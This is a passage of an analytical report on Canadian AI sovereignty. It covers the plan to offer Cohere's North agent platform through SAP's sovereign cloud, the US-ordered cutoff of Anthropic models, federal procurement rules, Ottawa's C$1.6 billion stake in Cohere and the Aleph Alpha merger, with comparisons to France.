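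A Canadian department whose invoice agent used Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening, with no notice and no say in the talks. It could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which stayed available. But a different model can behave differently with the same instructions, so Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check before switching whether they needed a new review. A finance department that skipped the review might have had its agent running again after the weekend, but producing incorrect payment drafts.

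The government can also sometimes limit access without a formal order. In the same month, OpenAI held back the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request and offered a preview only to government-approved partners, Wingrove and Metz reported.

### What would keep working, and what would not

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran only on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. In a private deployment, the weights of Command A+ would be on machines in Canada, and the model would keep running without Cohere's permission. The Apache 2.0 licence is also irrevocable, so as long as a customer keeps to its terms, Cohere could not lawfully take back the right to use the version already installed.

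This works only if nothing else in the system depends on an outside connection. If North checked a licence on Cohere's servers, for example, the agents could stop even though the model was still running. The department can test this before it signs by disconnecting a trial system from the internet for a few days. Cohere says North can run on a network with no outside connection, but SAP's version might be set up differently.

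An index built with one version of Embed can't be searched with another company's model, because the two models' vectors aren't compatible. If a department used Embed over the internet and lost access, it would have to reprocess its whole archive with a different model before it could search by meaning again. A local copy of Embed avoids this, so a contract should cover search models such as Embed as well as Command A+.

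Even a fully local installation would lose quite a lot:

- new models to replace Command A+;
- repairs to North, including updates to its scanning for hidden instructions;
- engineers who understand the system when it fails;
- replacement GPUs, if the same dispute affected Nvidia's exports.

A three-week interruption like the one in June would probably cause the agents few problems. A permanent one would leave the department with a working but ageing system and perhaps a year or two to replace it.

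Cohere is also a less likely target for a US order of this kind than Anthropic, because it is a Canadian company and anyone can already download the weights of its main model. It could still be exposed to US pressure, because it has business in the United States, uses American chips and relies on the American company CoreWeave for a Canadian data centre. Its planned merger with Aleph Alpha would also bring it under German and European law. North can run other companies' models, so if officials chose an American model that runs on its maker's servers, they would be in the same position as Anthropic's customers in June.

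### Enforceable controls or Canadian suppliers

Lawrence Zhang of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks Canada pays too much attention to who owns its cloud. In ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control*, he argues that ownership and location are poor substitutes for four kinds of control. Technical control is about who can read the data, operational control about who can administer the system, legal control about how a provider has to respond to foreign orders, and structural control about whether the customer can leave. A Canadian company that holds the customer's keys and makes it hard to move elsewhere could do worse on these measures than Microsoft.

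Zhang proposes that the government should:

1. design sensitive systems around the ways that breaches really happen, such as stolen passwords;
2. require customer-held keys, audit rights, notice of foreign orders and liability for breaches in its contracts;
3. build backups and recovery plans into critical systems;
4. make sure it can move its data and software to another provider;
5. pass a "blocking statute" that stops providers from obeying foreign disclosure orders that conflict with Canadian law, and makes them fight such orders;
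6. keep the strictest requirements for defence, intelligence and classified systems.

Good evidence suggests that Canadian ownership does not protect a company from foreign law. A US court claimed jurisdiction over a German company that had no American office, because it sold to American customers through its website. Similarly, an Ontario court recently ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud, through its Canadian subsidiary, to disclose data stored in France.

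Zhang also points out that reports from Microsoft, Google and Amazon show no case in which they gave US police a Canadian enterprise's cloud content. By contrast, attackers linked to China compromised at least 20 Canadian government networks in four years. Better passwords and tighter permissions will do far more to prevent theft than using a Canadian data centre.

ITIF discloses that Microsoft Canada helped pay for the report and says it kept full editorial independence. Microsoft would benefit if Ottawa followed the advice, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. The court cases and security breaches, however, don't depend on who paid for the report.

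Zhang's argument is strongest on disclosure, but his claim that access requires a legal process tied to a specific crime is true of criminal warrants and not of orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The reports about police requests don't show how often intelligence agencies get Canadian data. His main technical remedy, having customers hold the encryption keys, also works less well for AI than for storage because the model has to process unencrypted text.

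The best reply is that a government can make a supplier withdraw its service. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers would still have lost Fable 5 even if they had held every encryption key and had the right to audit every server. A blocking statute would not have helped, because the US government was not asking for their data. The supplier's nationality mattered a great deal, since the US government could give an American company an order on Friday afternoon and expect it to comply that evening.

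Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto's Munk School start from this risk and define sovereignty in the AI era as "freedom from coercion", according to GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion*. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for AI sovereignty*, reports that a Munk School analysis also called for Canada to avoid relying on foreign-controlled models, for example by supporting Cohere.

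Zhang's answer is to keep backups and be ready to change providers. He adds that a Canadian cloud with weaker engineering might fail more often than an American one. Both points are fair, but a backup helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the original. A backup with Microsoft would probably protect an Amazon customer against a fire, but not against an order from Washington that covered both companies.

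Canada's dependence on a few American suppliers makes this a serious problem. Three US companies account for about 85 percent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to the Royal Bank of Canada's report *Sovereign AI* (2026). Another three account for roughly 88 percent of business use of large AI models, and Nvidia has about 80 to 90 percent of the market for advanced AI chips. The report explicitly ties only the cloud figure to Canada.

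Global News (2026) reported that the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, an advocacy group, also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 85 percent of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66 percent worldwide. The group put Amazon's share in Canada at 42 percent, Microsoft's at 31 and Google's at 12, according to CJME. A department that follows Zhang's advice and spreads its systems across two large providers will therefore usually end up with two American ones.

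Buying Canadian at every layer isn't possible either, because there is no Canadian alternative to Nvidia's best chips and van Es found none for ERP software. Canadian supply is most valuable where a foreign order could stop the service within hours. In this plan, those layers are the host and the model, where Bell and Cohere would reduce the risk. For chips and ERP software, where a cut-off would take months to disrupt the service, spare parts, exportable records and a tested recovery plan are a more realistic defence.

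## Federal purchasing and public investment in Cohere

The federal government could become one of Cohere's largest customers, but so far it has bought very little from the company. Cohere's two published federal contracts are together worth about C$1.3 million. By comparison, the government has spent almost C$1.3 billion since 2021 on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Global News' *Department of National Defence using U.S. cloud services*.

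| Supplier | Federal spending |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, since 2021 | More than C$1 billion |
| Amazon, since 2021 | C$247.4 million |
| Google, since 2021 | About C$22 million |
| Cohere, one-year licence for the CANChat assistant | C$339,000 |
| Cohere, one year of North for the innovation department | C$965,790 |

The American figures come from the government's answer to a question by Todd Doherty, a Conservative MP. They cover systems that would be hard to replace quickly. Amazon hosts software that the air force uses to coordinate aircraft, and Microsoft's cloud supports the military pay platform. The Logic reported that federal officials who reviewed the government's dealings with Amazon concluded that the government was "very reliant" on the company. The buying has continued, and Cosh (2026), in *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*, put the department's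 new contracts with the three companies at C$67.7 million.

If all 1,400 permitted users at the innovation department get access, the North contract costs about C$690 per user per year. At that rate, 100,000 federal users would bring Cohere about C$69 million a year, although a buyer that large would probably get a discount.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's award notice, *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, lists the contract as non-competitive and gives "Exclusive Rights" as the reason. Only Cohere can license North, so a department that wants North, rather than an agent platform in general, can argue for skipping a competition.

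Ottawa is also reorganising how it buys technology. *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the government plans to combine federal technology functions in a new body, Digital Transformation Canada, and give procurement a bigger role in modernisation. That could help Cohere because it would have fewer buyers to persuade, but one refusal would also lose it more business.

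### Buy Canadian and foreign-owned suppliers

The government's Buy Canadian policy, which took effect on 16 December 2025, probably makes little practical difference to SAP, although the company is German.

The Buy Canadian Policy's supplier rules give Canadian companies an advantage when officials score bids in strategic sectors, such as infrastructure and transportation. The rules first applied to purchases of C$25 million or more, and the threshold was due to fall to C$5 million by 15 June 2026. According to the law firm Blakes' *Federal Government Rolls Out Its Buy Canadian Policy* (2026), a supplier counts as Canadian if, among other things, it has a permanent place of business in Canada that is open during normal hours. There is no minimum number of Canadian employees, but a supplier can't pass nearly all the work to people abroad. SAP Canada would very probably qualify, because it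 has an office in Toronto and promises to run its sovereign cloud with staff in Canada.

SAP could also win federal contracts under a separate policy on reciprocal procurement. This policy lets Ottawa award non-defence contracts to suppliers from trusted partners that open their own public contracts to Canadians. Canada's trade agreement with the European Union covers government purchasing, so SAP, as a German supplier, should benefit.

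The loose definition of "Canadian" matters for companies other than SAP. Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, reported that the government described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad. Cohere has gained little from the policy so far, since both of its published contracts are far below even the lower threshold.

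### The sovereign public cloud notice

Shared Services Canada is planning a much stricter purchase. It set out its terms in Shared Services Canada's *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION*, a notice that closed on 3 March 2026. The department wants to buy cloud infrastructure and platform services on these conditions:

- Government data must stay in Canada while the provider stores, processes and transmits them.
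- Neither the provider nor its ultimate parent may be subject to foreign laws that could force it to disclose data or interrupt service without Canada's written consent.
- Only small and medium-sized businesses, as Statistics Canada defines them, may bid in the open competition.

SAP is far too large to bid, and it also fails the condition on foreign laws because its parent is German. A small Canadian host could bid and install SAP's On-Site equipment, but SAP would still operate the cloud, so the bid would very probably fail the same condition. Bell is too large to bid, whatever its legal position.

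This doesn't stop SAP from selling to Ottawa. The notice covers the cloud infrastructure that applications run on, not ERP software, and Shared Services Canada describes the sovereign stream as an addition to its other ways of buying cloud services. For the main one, Shared Services Canada's *Final Challenge-Based Solicitation (CBS)* invited bids from only four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts would cover data up to Protected B, including high-value assets, for an estimated 300 months, or 25 years, compared with an estimated 99 months for the sovereign stream.

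Ottawa has planned a sovereign purchase that excludes American companies. It has also planned a much longer purchase for which all the bidders are American, and a department that uses it could keep its records under US jurisdiction until the 2050s.

Shared Services Canada expected to publish draft documents for the sovereign competition between April and June 2026 and to launch it by the end of September. As of early December, there is no clear public sign that it has opened. The government may also make smaller, targeted purchases without advertising them, so some sovereign buying could already be under way. The government has invoked a national security exception, which exempts the whole stream from trade agreements.

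The exception hasn't ended the trade dispute. The US Trade Representative's 2026 report on trade barriers listed Canada's sovereign cloud plan for the first time, according to the University of Georgia's *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*. The plan could become a bargaining point as Canada and the United States review their trade agreement with Mexico, and Ottawa might soften the conditions before anyone bids.

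### "AI for All" and the test of ownership

Prime Minister Mark Carney released a national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the government wants to rely less on American technology companies and to treat AI as critical infrastructure, on a par with energy and defence. These goals favour companies like Cohere, but a strategy does not commit any department to buying anything.

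The strategy also gave buyers no single test of what counts as sovereign. BetaKit's opinion article *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* criticized Ottawa for applying the term differently to different programmes. The sovereign cloud notice and the Buy Canadian policy show that the criticism is fair.

On 26 November, AI Minister Evan Solomon announced that the AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing for Canadian companies, would pay up to 80 percent of eligible costs if they buy from a sovereign provider (Nichols, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). The provider must be Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). The fund has grown to C$1 billion from the C$300 million Ottawa set aside in March 2025.

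The three tests give quite different results for the companies in the SAP plan:

| Test | SAP | Bell | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Canadian: a permanent place of business in Canada | Very probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compute fund: Canadian ownership and control | Fails | Very probably passes | Says it will stay Canadian-owned |
| Sovereign cloud: modest size and no exposure to foreign orders | Fails | Fails on size | Very probably fails |

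The fund subsidises computing, so it would not pay for an ERP system or North licences. But it gives Canadian companies a strong reason to rent machines from Bell or another domestic provider. A company with C$1 million in eligible costs could pay as little as C$200,000 of that itself.

### Rivals for the same work

SAP, Bell and Cohere sell different layers of the service, so they face different competitors. The most advanced Canadian rival in hosting is ThinkOn, a Toronto-area cloud company. In June, ThinkOn (2026) announced that it had built the infrastructure for the government's own sovereign AI platform, which serves thousands of employees in 23 departments. CANChat was the platform's first application.

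ThinkOn threatens Bell and SAP but not really Cohere, since one of the models in CANChat is Cohere's Command A. If Cohere can reach civil servants through ThinkOn's cloud, it needs SAP's cloud only to get closer to the accounting records.

ThinkOn's operations in the United States could disqualify it from the sovereign cloud competition if Shared Services Canada strictly applies the condition on foreign law. ThinkOn has joined other Canadian providers in a combined offer to government, described in BetaKit's *Canadian cloud providers unite to launch sovereign cloud offering for government*. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it is working with TELUS, a competitor of Bell, on large data centres for sovereign AI.

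Security approval requirements limit the number of companies that can compete for sensitive federal work. *Canadian firms are ready to help with digital sovereignty* (Osman, 2026) reports that Ottawa has agreements with eight companies for sensitive cloud services, of which only ThinkOn is Canadian. Nakisa, a Montreal software company, spent about 18 months documenting roughly 300 criteria, most of which it already met, to obtain its Protected B approval this year. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank on economic sovereignty, told Osman that smaller Canadian firms would find it "really hard" to do the same. Reserving a competition for small businesses may therefore leave Ottawa with very few firms that can handle sensitive data.

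Nakisa is also one of SAP's few Canadian competitors. Federal officials have considered its software for human resources, finance and property, which overlaps with part of an ERP system. But Nakisa has sold the government only about C$2.9 million of work in 20 years. The government has already hired another company, Dayforce, to replace its troubled Phoenix payroll system under a C$350 million contract, according to Global News' *Ottawa spent more than $800M on AI contracts over 3 years*.

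Employees using CANChat can choose models from OpenAI, Google and Meta instead of Cohere's, and many already have Microsoft Copilot. Hemmadi reported in February that Shared Services Canada had chosen suppliers including IBM, Microsoft and the Canadian company OpenText for a separate list of approved generative AI tools. Cohere was not on the list, but officials planned to reopen the process in the spring so that Cohere and others could apply.

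### C$240 million and an American data centre

Ottawa began supporting Cohere financially well before it bought any software for CANChat. In December 2024, it announced funding for Cohere to obtain more computing power in Canada. It settled the terms the following March, agreeing to provide up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). Cohere was the first recipient under the C$700 million AI Compute Challenge and could receive about a third of the programme's funding.

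Cohere had been training its models on American infrastructure because it couldn't get enough computing capacity in Canada. Under the new project, it would buy capacity in a Canadian data centre built by CoreWeave, a cloud company based in New Jersey. Cohere would be the main tenant, and other companies could also rent capacity.

Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that some Canadian data centre operators objected to public money helping pay for an American rival's building. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst replied that the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior government official said that the choice was Cohere's and that no other Canadian AI company was large enough to justify a new facility. The official expected later projects to use Canadian suppliers.

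The operators' complaint was reasonable. Ottawa wanted domestic computing but paid for computing that was located in Canada and controlled from the United States. That arrangement would fail the test Ottawa now uses for the compute fund. Still, US control is a smaller risk here than it would be for a department's accounts, because a US order that stopped CoreWeave from serving Cohere would delay Cohere's next model but would not affect models already installed for customers.

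### A memorandum and two contracts

On 19 August 2025, Solomon and Procurement Minister Joël Lightbound signed a memorandum with Cohere to explore using its technology in government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum was non-binding, and Ottawa had awarded no contracts through it at the time, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Ottawa later signed a similar memorandum with Coveo, a Montreal company whose software helps chatbots find information.

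Cohere followed up by lobbying senior officials, demonstrating its tools to departments and hiring sales staff in Ottawa, The Logic reported. The CANChat licence began that November and the North contract the next March. Solomon had told Hemmadi in December that such memorandums "are leading toward contracts", and Cohere's did, though the contracts were small. Cohere also had a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, which has declined to disclose the details.

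### The C$1.6 billion stake

On 29 October 2026, Carney announced the largest commitment, an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere's shares. This investment and the computing project bring Ottawa's offers to Cohere to as much as C$1.84 billion, roughly 1,400 times the value of its published contracts with the company.

The government will pay in stages, while Cohere reports regularly on its commitments. Cohere must stay incorporated in Canada and keep a headquarters there. By 2030, it must create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in the country and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing there. It also has to fund research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister of Canada.

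These are large promises for a company of Cohere's size. Paying in stages gives Ottawa some leverage, since it could presumably withhold a later payment if Cohere fell behind. But the computing commitment covers only the machines' location, not their ownership, so Cohere could meet it by renting more capacity from CoreWeave.

Carney announced a commitment to buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) goes slightly further than that announcement. However, Ottawa may have already bought some of its shares, because Cohere had completed the first part of the financing round that day.

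*Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bloomberg put Cohere's valuation at US$20.5 billion before the new money. The article also gives Ottawa's stake as US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about C$1.40 per US dollar. At that rate, the valuation is C$28.8 billion, and adding the C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise gives C$35.8 billion, which agrees with Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion. Cohere's figure therefore includes money it had not yet fully raised.

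If Cohere raises the whole amount and Ottawa buys ordinary shares at that price, C$1.6 billion would give the government about 4.5 percent of the company. With such a small share of the votes, the government would depend mainly on its written agreement with Cohere to enforce the promises about jobs and headquarters.

Schwarz Group, a German retailer, leads the round. Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors alongside Ottawa, while Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. Cohere would not say how much it had secured, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it".

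Cohere also reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than 165 percent in the year to the end of September, and that its customer count had risen twentyfold to 300. These figures imply that the average customer pays about 13 percent of what it did a year earlier, because revenue grew to about 2.65 times its earlier level while the number of customers grew to 20 times. New customers often start small, and Cohere may expect them to spend more later. But the growth rate doesn't show whether C$35.7 billion is a sensible price without the revenue figure itself.

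### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere also announced a plan to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, in Berlin on 24 April 2026. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, so the merger is effectively a takeover, as The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* pointed out. The German government is expected to be a major customer.

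Schwarz Group, already a large investor in Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million in "structured financing", according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). That term often means an investment with special rights, such as being repaid before other shareholders, so Schwarz could have more influence than its share of the money would normally give it.

In April, the plan was for a company headquartered in Canada, and Cohere said it would remain Canadian-owned, The Logic reported. By the time the companies signed their agreement on 16 September, the plan had changed to two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Ottawa's condition in October was that Cohere keep "Canadian headquarters", which is compatible with having another in Berlin.

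Cohere (2026) announced that the merged company would have "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". How much these protect Canada depends on who can enforce them. A federal veto over a foreign takeover or a transfer of the models' ownership abroad would give a Canadian department good protection against losing its supplier, while a board policy that shareholders could vote to change would give much less. A buyer should ask to see the terms and ask whether they would still apply after a stock market listing.

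Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha needed regulatory approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). On 29 October, Cohere was still in the "final steps" of the purchase, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026), so Ottawa committed its money to Cohere before the merger had closed.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

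Several of Cohere's investors also buy from it, sell to it or set rules for it:

| Party | Interest in Cohere | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Up to C$1.6 billion in shares | Buys Cohere's software, writes the purchasing rules and assesses cloud security |
| Bell | Invests through Bell Ventures | Uses North, and plans to host Cohere's models and SAP's cloud |
| SAP | Invested in 2023 | Sells ERP software to Ottawa and plans to offer North with it |
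| Nvidia | Invested before and in this round | Makes the chips that Cohere's models run on |
| Schwarz Group | Leads the round | Major investor in Aleph Alpha |

Bell could invest in Cohere and get the money back as rent for data centre space, and Nvidia could get its money back when Cohere or its host buys chips. Such arrangements are legal and common in AI, but they make private investment weaker evidence that Cohere is worth the price, because Bell and Nvidia may profit from Cohere's spending even if its shares do badly. SAP's recommendation of North also carries less weight, since SAP would gain both from selling it and from any rise in Cohere's value.

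Ottawa's conflict of interest is more political than financial. It owns about 4.5 percent of Cohere's shares, so it would recover very little of any overpayment on a contract. But ministers have tied their reputations to Cohere, and Carney said when he announced the stake that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". This could discourage an official from rejecting North in favour of Microsoft's agents, or from reporting a weakness in North's security.

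Competitors may also find it hard to complain. According to the law firm Blakes, companies have effectively been unable since December 2025 to challenge federal preferences for Canadian suppliers before the Canadian International Trade Tribunal, which reviews complaints about government contracts. The government can reduce the risk by keeping whoever manages its Cohere shares out of purchasing and security decisions, and by publishing its reasons when it buys from Cohere without a competition.

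### The case for the stake and the case against it

Carney justifies the investment by saying Canada needs to be able to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". He says a larger Cohere would give businesses and governments more control over sensitive data. Solomon supports the investment because he wants founders to be able to build a global company without leaving Canada. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the investment a vote of confidence and described Cohere as the largest AI company outside the United States and China.

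Carney has the stronger argument, especially after the US order that cut off Anthropic's models in June. Canadian departments can already install Command A+ without a public stake, but they will need a replacement, and Canadian companies may not still be making large models in 2030. Training them is expensive, and Cohere's current model is far behind its competitors. Public money could help keep a domestic supplier going until it catches up.

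The federal government could also end up funding a supplier that never succeeds. In the University of Ottawa's 2025 article *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service*, Timothy Lethbridge, a professor of software engineering at the university, warned that "commitment to a specific technology can be precarious" because the field advances so quickly. He was discussing the non-binding memorandum, but his warning applies even more to a shareholding. The government can let a one-year licence expire, while selling C$1.6 billion of shares in a private company is slow and would suggest that it had lost confidence in the company.

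Lawrence Zhang's argument that control matters more than ownership also counts against the stake, since a department could have the controls he recommends without the government owning shares. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) reports that speakers at an August webinar made a similar point about AI in general. They argued that Canada could protect its data without building and owning all the technology, and that the strategy's C$2.3 billion was too little to change who owns the infrastructure.

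On balance, the federal stake is a defensible bet on having a Canadian model maker in the future, but a poor reason for a department to buy North today. A federal shareholding doesn't improve how accurately North processes a department's invoices, and a competing product on the same private machines may do it better.

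## What has been delivered since February 2026

Ten months after SAP and Cohere announced their plan, there is no public sign that a Canadian customer can buy or use North in SAP's sovereign cloud. No launch date, customer or contract has appeared in news coverage up to early December 2026. Cohere sold the software directly in both of its published federal contracts.

Between February and late August, SAP Canada published news about its security assessments, the national AI strategy and a project that teaches students with hockey statistics, but nothing about a launch of North. In early July, SAP's general sovereign cloud page listed the Canadian options and advertised EU AI Cloud, but didn't mention Cohere or North. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) still described North in Canada as an SAP plan, but the article was repeating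 the February plan, so it is weak evidence of North's status in October.

SAP would probably have advertised a full launch, so the lack of publicity is fairly good evidence that there hasn't been one. It is much weaker evidence against a small trial, especially with a defence customer that wants to stay anonymous. A quiet sale would be more likely to appear in SAP's product roadmap, its release notes or the full federal contract records, and none of the evidence above comes from those sources.

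The underlying cloud has changed more. SAP completed two Canadian security assessments in March, and in its May guide to new products, SAP (2026) wrote that Canadian customers could already run its sovereign ERP service on Microsoft Azure. They can now choose between Amazon, Microsoft and On-Site, so the clearest addition to the Canadian service since February is a second American host. This is useful to departments that already work with Microsoft, but it doesn't address concerns about US law.

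### SAP's June article and the Bell memorandum

On 17 June, SAP Canada wrote about the partnership again in *Canada Needs AI Power, and Control*, an article about the national AI strategy. Five days earlier, Anthropic had shut down its two strongest models on US orders, and SAP cited the shutdown in arguing for infrastructure under Canadian control.

SAP wrote that the Cohere partnership "is designed to deliver" sovereign AI and that the alliance with Bell "would ensure" that critical systems stay under Canadian control. SAP was addressing a government that was choosing suppliers and had just seen foreign users lose access to an American model, so if either service had been running, SAP had good reason to say so. Its cautious wording is decent evidence that neither was running in mid-June.

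It also suggests that the memorandum with Bell had not become a contract. In February, Bell (2026) wrote that the companies "aim to deliver" a joint cloud, and SAP's "would" four months later is no firmer. By late August, SAP Canada had announced neither a contract with Bell nor a joint site. Bell could have signed a contract or built a site without SAP announcing it, so a buyer should ask Bell for the address of a working site.

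SAP listed "national security systems" among the workloads the Bell cloud would protect. That goal is ambitious because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security doesn't assess commercial clouds above Protected B.

Most of the article is about what SAP wants from Ottawa over the next year. SAP wants a few AI "missions" with measurable results, such as shorter waits for public services, run by people with real authority. It also wants investment in a Canadian sovereign stack, based on a clear definition of sovereignty, and purchasing rules that put control first and make the government an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders help a supplier grow.

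The request for a definition may partly explain why North hasn't been delivered. SAP wrote that if Ottawa set standards and applied them in procurement, its suppliers could "marshal the necessary resources and invest in the infrastructure". SAP may be waiting to learn what will count as sovereign, and may prefer to have a buyer, before it pays for GPUs and data centre space. This is an inference, but Bell also said in February that its plans assumed enough public-sector demand. Ottawa has little reason to promise orders for a service with no price or date.

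SAP also has a stake in how Ottawa defines sovereignty. It rejected "dogmatic autarky" and asked for "thoughtful legal and operational control." SAP Canada can make a good case on operational control, but legal control is harder to show because its parent company is German. It would also fail the ownership test that Ottawa chose in November for its compute fund.

### North in Europe

SAP and Cohere said in February that they would launch "globally", beginning in Canada. SAP has said more about North in Europe than in Canada, but a working service is hard to find in either place.

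SAP's accounts of the European work aren't fully consistent. Its February release referred to the "previous integration" of North into its European cloud. But according to Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), in May SAP was still planning general availability for June 2026 on SAP Business AI Platform, which combines BTP with SAP's data and AI products.

If North was due to go on general sale in June, most European customers can't have had it in February. SAP's engineers may have connected the two products by then, and a few customers may have been testing them. But a Canadian official who read about a "previous integration" would reasonably have thought that SAP was bringing to Canada something Europeans already used.

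There is no clear public sign that SAP met the June date. As of August, SAP's *EU AI cloud* product page listed Mistral AI and "Cohere Enterprise" as featured partners but did not mention North. SAP may have sold North under the name Cohere Enterprise, since it credited Cohere Enterprise with "workflow orchestration", which is roughly what North does.

By May, SAP had put software from the French model maker Mistral on general sale, ahead of Cohere's North. It runs on SAP's own cloud infrastructure. Customers of either product were supposed to get an AI assistant, ready-made agents and tools for designing their own, and to control the infrastructure, models and prompts. This is SAP's fullest description of what customers would get with North, and Canadian buyers could use it as a checklist.

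A European launch would not automatically bring North to Canada. SAP has no data centres of its own in Canada, so it can't simply repeat the European arrangement there. On-Site is the most likely way to offer North in Canada because it uses the same cloud software, but someone still has to provide the building and the GPUs.

### The French sovereign cloud

France is a better comparison for the Canadian plan, because SAP is also working there with local hosting companies and a local AI company. On 19 March 2026, SAP (2026) announced its sovereign cloud on Bleu, a company owned by Orange and Capgemini that offers Microsoft's cloud software from France. SAP named Mistral AI among its French partners but didn't say Mistral's models would run on Bleu.

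SAP said that digital sovereignty had moved "from political debate to operational reality in France". Bleu was still trying to obtain SecNumCloud, the qualification that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI gives to trusted clouds. According to cloudmagazin (2026), the first fully compliant services were due in mid-2026 and 80 percent by the end of the year.

Bleu itself went on general sale only in October. Clapaud (2026), in *Le cloud Bleu est là*, reported that Bleu had several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. The same month, LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026) reported that not all of SAP's products would be available in SecNumCloud-qualified environments until 2029.

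The two timetables may be compatible, because SAP sells many products and the last fifth could easily take longer than the rest. But a French ministry that heard "operational reality" in March would have been wrong to assume that it could move everything soon. A Canadian buyer should ask for a date for each product, since the launch date for S/4HANA doesn't indicate when North will be available.

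SAP was more specific about a second French host. In April, SAP (2026) announced it would deploy its private cloud ERP on S3NS, a company that the defence group Thales set up with Google Cloud. S3NS's platform already had SecNumCloud qualification. SAP promised the service by the second half of 2026 and called it "not only an intent, but a strong commitment".

| | North in Canada | SAP on Bleu | SAP on S3NS |
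|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 February 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| First date given | None | Mid-2026, per cloudmagazin | Second half of 2026 |
| Named customer | None | None | Thales |
| Government approval when announced | No known assessment of North | Bleu still seeking SecNumCloud | S3NS platform already qualified |

Thales controls S3NS, so it is buying from its own subsidiary, which makes it a less significant customer than it appears. It still has concrete plans to move finance, purchasing, manufacturing and its supply chain to the new system. Other software companies are also moving to S3NS. *Cloud de confiance* (Ducellier, 2026) reported on 2 December that ServiceNow was joining SAP there.

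Arquus, a French defence manufacturer, decided not to wait for either host. It is putting S/4HANA on OVHcloud, a French cloud company, with help from the consultancy Sopra Steria, according to LeMagIT's *Comment Arquus prépare le déploiement de son ERP sur un cloud souverain*. It expects the system to go into production in January 2027. A Canadian organisation that wants to move quickly could look for a similar arrangement with a domestic host, but it would need to agree with SAP on who runs and updates the software.

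French buyers have a large advantage over Canadian ones because France's SecNumCloud qualification covers exposure to foreign law as well as security. A French ministry can check whether a host is qualified instead of working out the legal position itself. The Canadian cyber centre's assessment doesn't cover exposure to foreign law, and American providers pass it. SAP made much the same comparison in June, when it cited France as a model for Canadian procurement.

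The Bell plan would have an advantage over the French services because it would rely less on American software. Bleu depends on Microsoft's software and S3NS on Google's, so a US order that stopped updates could gradually weaken both, even though French companies own them. On-Site runs on SAP's mostly open-source cloud software, and a Canadian customer would rely on American suppliers mainly for chips.

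### Cohere among SAP's 70 models

Cohere is one of SAP's many model suppliers, and not the main one. In October, SAP (2026) announced that customers could choose from more than 70 AI models in Joule Studio, its software for building agents. Manoj Swaminathan, SAP's product chief, said the choice helped customers control costs and avoid depending on one provider.

Anthropic has the leading role in SAP's AI plans. In May, SAP planned to make Claude "a primary reasoning and agentic capability" across its products and presented Mistral and Cohere as "sovereign model options". SAP and Anthropic also planned to build agents for the public sector, health care and utilities, which are among the customers SAP and Cohere are pursuing in Canada.

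It isn't clear which Cohere models SAP customers can use today. A third-party catalogue, modelcompare.dev's *command a reasoning*, lists Command A Reasoning in SAP AI Core. That model can call tools but can't read images, and it is older than Command A+. The website advises readers to check some of the details with SAP, so the listing suggests that the model is available but doesn't prove it.

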